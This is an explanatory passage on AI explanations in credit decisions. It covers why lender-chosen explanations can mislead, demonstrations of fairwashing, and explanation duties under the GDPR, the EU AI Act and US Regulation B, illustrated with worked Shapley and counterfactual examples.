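Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the interests of the people involved matter as much as the explanation method. In a cooperative setting, such as debugging, everyone wants the most informative explanation, but in an adversarial setting the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests. For example, a bank that has refused a loan has an incentive to choose an explanation that is hard to contest, because the applicant may use it to challenge the decision.

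The bank has plenty to choose from. It selects the explanation method and its settings, the data that the method uses for comparison, and the model itself. Bordt and colleagues tested how much such choices matter on standard datasets:

| Data | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| German credit records | Counterfactual explanations for one person | More than 100 for each individual |
| German credit records | Counterfactuals from one model, tried on a second model that made the same decision | Fewer than half also worked on the second |
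| Diabetes patients | SHAP explanations of two models that agreed on 94% of predictions | Could differ considerably for the same patient, even when the predictions agreed |
| Breast cancer | SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy and one trained on random labels | Hard to tell apart |

The lender has similar freedom with the loan network. If it used a baseline of zero instead of the ideal applicant, it could truthfully say that nothing had counted against applicant (1,0,0).

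Counterfactuals also let the lender choose what to tell the applicant. Suppose savings can take any value from 0 to 1, and D is the share of an old debt that is still unpaid. Applicant (1,0,1) could get the loan by raising savings to 0.75, or by paying off the debt and raising savings to 0.25. Both statements are true, but a lender that wants its old debts repaid might mention only the second. Rudin points out that the easiest change depends on the applicant's circumstances, which the lender usually doesn't know.

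Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so an outside examiner can't show that the bank chose the wrong explanation. The examiner can check whether explanations are consistent with the model, but only by running the model on chosen inputs. With that access, the examiner doesn't need the bank's explanations and can test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups.

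This is a strong argument against relying on explanations that the bank selects, but some explanations are still better than others. An explanation that makes a false prediction about the network is wrong, whoever chose it, and a counterfactual is particularly easy to test by running the network on the changed input. A regulator could also reduce the bank's freedom by fixing the method and the baseline in advance, although the bank would still choose the model.

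The argument also doesn't rule out explanation methods as tools for examiners. SpRAy revealed a shortcut for classifying aeroplanes that people had missed, and an auditor who doesn't know what to look for could use a lead like that. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation algorithms, but they care that the examiner, not the bank, designs and runs the tests.

Applicants are in a weaker position than examiners because they usually see only one decision and one explanation. They can't run the bank's model, and they may never deal with the bank again, so the bank has little reason to protect its reputation with them. Even if direct testing is better, someone needs the power to do it for them.

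### Explanations made to look innocent

A bank can also build a misleading explanation rather than just choose a convenient one. Bordt and colleagues cite several demonstrations of this. Many attribution methods run a model on inputs that don't resemble any real person. Someone who controls the model can change its behaviour on those inputs without changing any real decision, and so make a forbidden variable appear unimportant. Other researchers manipulated gradient-based attributions by adding variables to the data.

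Substitute rules have the same weakness. In 2019 Aïvodji and colleagues showed that a search through many rule lists can find one that agrees closely with an unfair model but looks much fairer. They called this fairwashing. High fidelity doesn't prevent fairwashing, because a rule list can match most of the model's decisions and still differ on exactly the people the model treats badly.

These demonstrations show that companies could do this, but not how often they do. They also show why a clean attribution or rule set is not good evidence of innocence when it comes from the organisation under suspicion. An auditor should choose the test inputs, include realistic examples of people from every group concerned, and check fidelity separately for each group.

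### What European law asks for

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the GDPR allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, Article 22 gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

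Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it contained no general right to one, and that the Court of Justice of the European Union would have to settle what its provisions required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an explanation of how the system worked and of the result.

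The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later told the customer that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it provided suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false. The Court of Justice held that if the actual assessment had produced a different result, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference.

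The Court required an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a form that lets the person understand which of their data the system used. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company must explain the procedure even if it is complex. The Court added that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

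A counterfactual could therefore meet the duty. Applicant (1,0,0) could receive a list of the three inputs and the statement "with savings, we would have approved the loan". A short mined rule might also work, but the words "actually applied" mean that it would at least have to match the network's decision for that applicant. A table of Shapley values would need a plain-language translation that also explained the baseline.

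Companies can't refuse to disclose information just by claiming it is a trade secret. They have to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. This partly addresses the worry about adversarial explanations, because an independent body can see material that the applicant can't.

The right also applies to companies that calculate scores for others. According to Mondaq's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court decided in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reported that they were still under negotiation.

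The judgment requires an explanation so that people can later argue about whether the decision was justified. The Court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation itself doesn't have to prove that those reasons were good.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right, for people who suffer significant adverse effects from a decision that an organisation based on certain high-risk AI systems. They can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those for detecting fraud. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. It could matter most when a clerk makes the final decision using a network's score, since the GDPR provisions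 concern only fully automated decisions.

It is less clear when people can use this right. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, shows that the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules for systems such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027. It didn't postpone Article 86, so on a literal reading that article already applies. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed, so a lender could argue that nobody can use the right until those rules take effect.

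None of the three kinds of output fully meets Article 86 by itself. A mined rule or a counterfactual could give the main elements of a loan decision, but the lender would also have to explain the network's role, including who chose the threshold of 1.5 and whether a clerk could overrule the result.

### Adverse-action notices in the United States

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees the regulation, withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but this duty comes from the Act and the regulation.

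An attribution suits this duty well if the lender uses a sensible baseline. The official commentary on Regulation B doesn't require a particular method for choosing reasons from a credit score. It suggests comparing the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. The nearest equivalents for (1,0,0) in the loan network give these Shapley values:

| Baseline | Income | Savings | Default | Total |
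|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1), the approved applicant with the lowest score | 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| All eight kinds of applicant, equally common | 0.625 | −0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| (0,0,0), an applicant with nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both suggested comparisons show missing savings as the only reason against the applicant. The zero baseline gives no reason for the refusal, so a lender couldn't use it to write the notice.

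These notices also explain a decision without having to justify it. According to the commentary, the lender must disclose the actual reasons, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with creditworthiness. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Age of automobile" can therefore be a proper notice, although the applicant may reasonably think it's a poor reason to refuse a loan.

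The duties and the outputs that could meet them compare as follows:

| Duty | Most suitable output | What the organisation must add |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A tested counterfactual or a short rule that holds for the person | Which personal data the system used and how, in plain language |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A short rule or a counterfactual | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the final decision |
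| US adverse-action notice | An attribution with approved or typical applicants as the baseline | A translation into specific principal reasons |

Visualisation has only a supporting role in all three. The GDPR's introductory text recommends it where appropriate to make information easier to understand, so a lender could include a chart of the contributions. A picture of the ideal applicant would be a poor substitute because it doesn't show which difference from the actual applicant led to the refusal.
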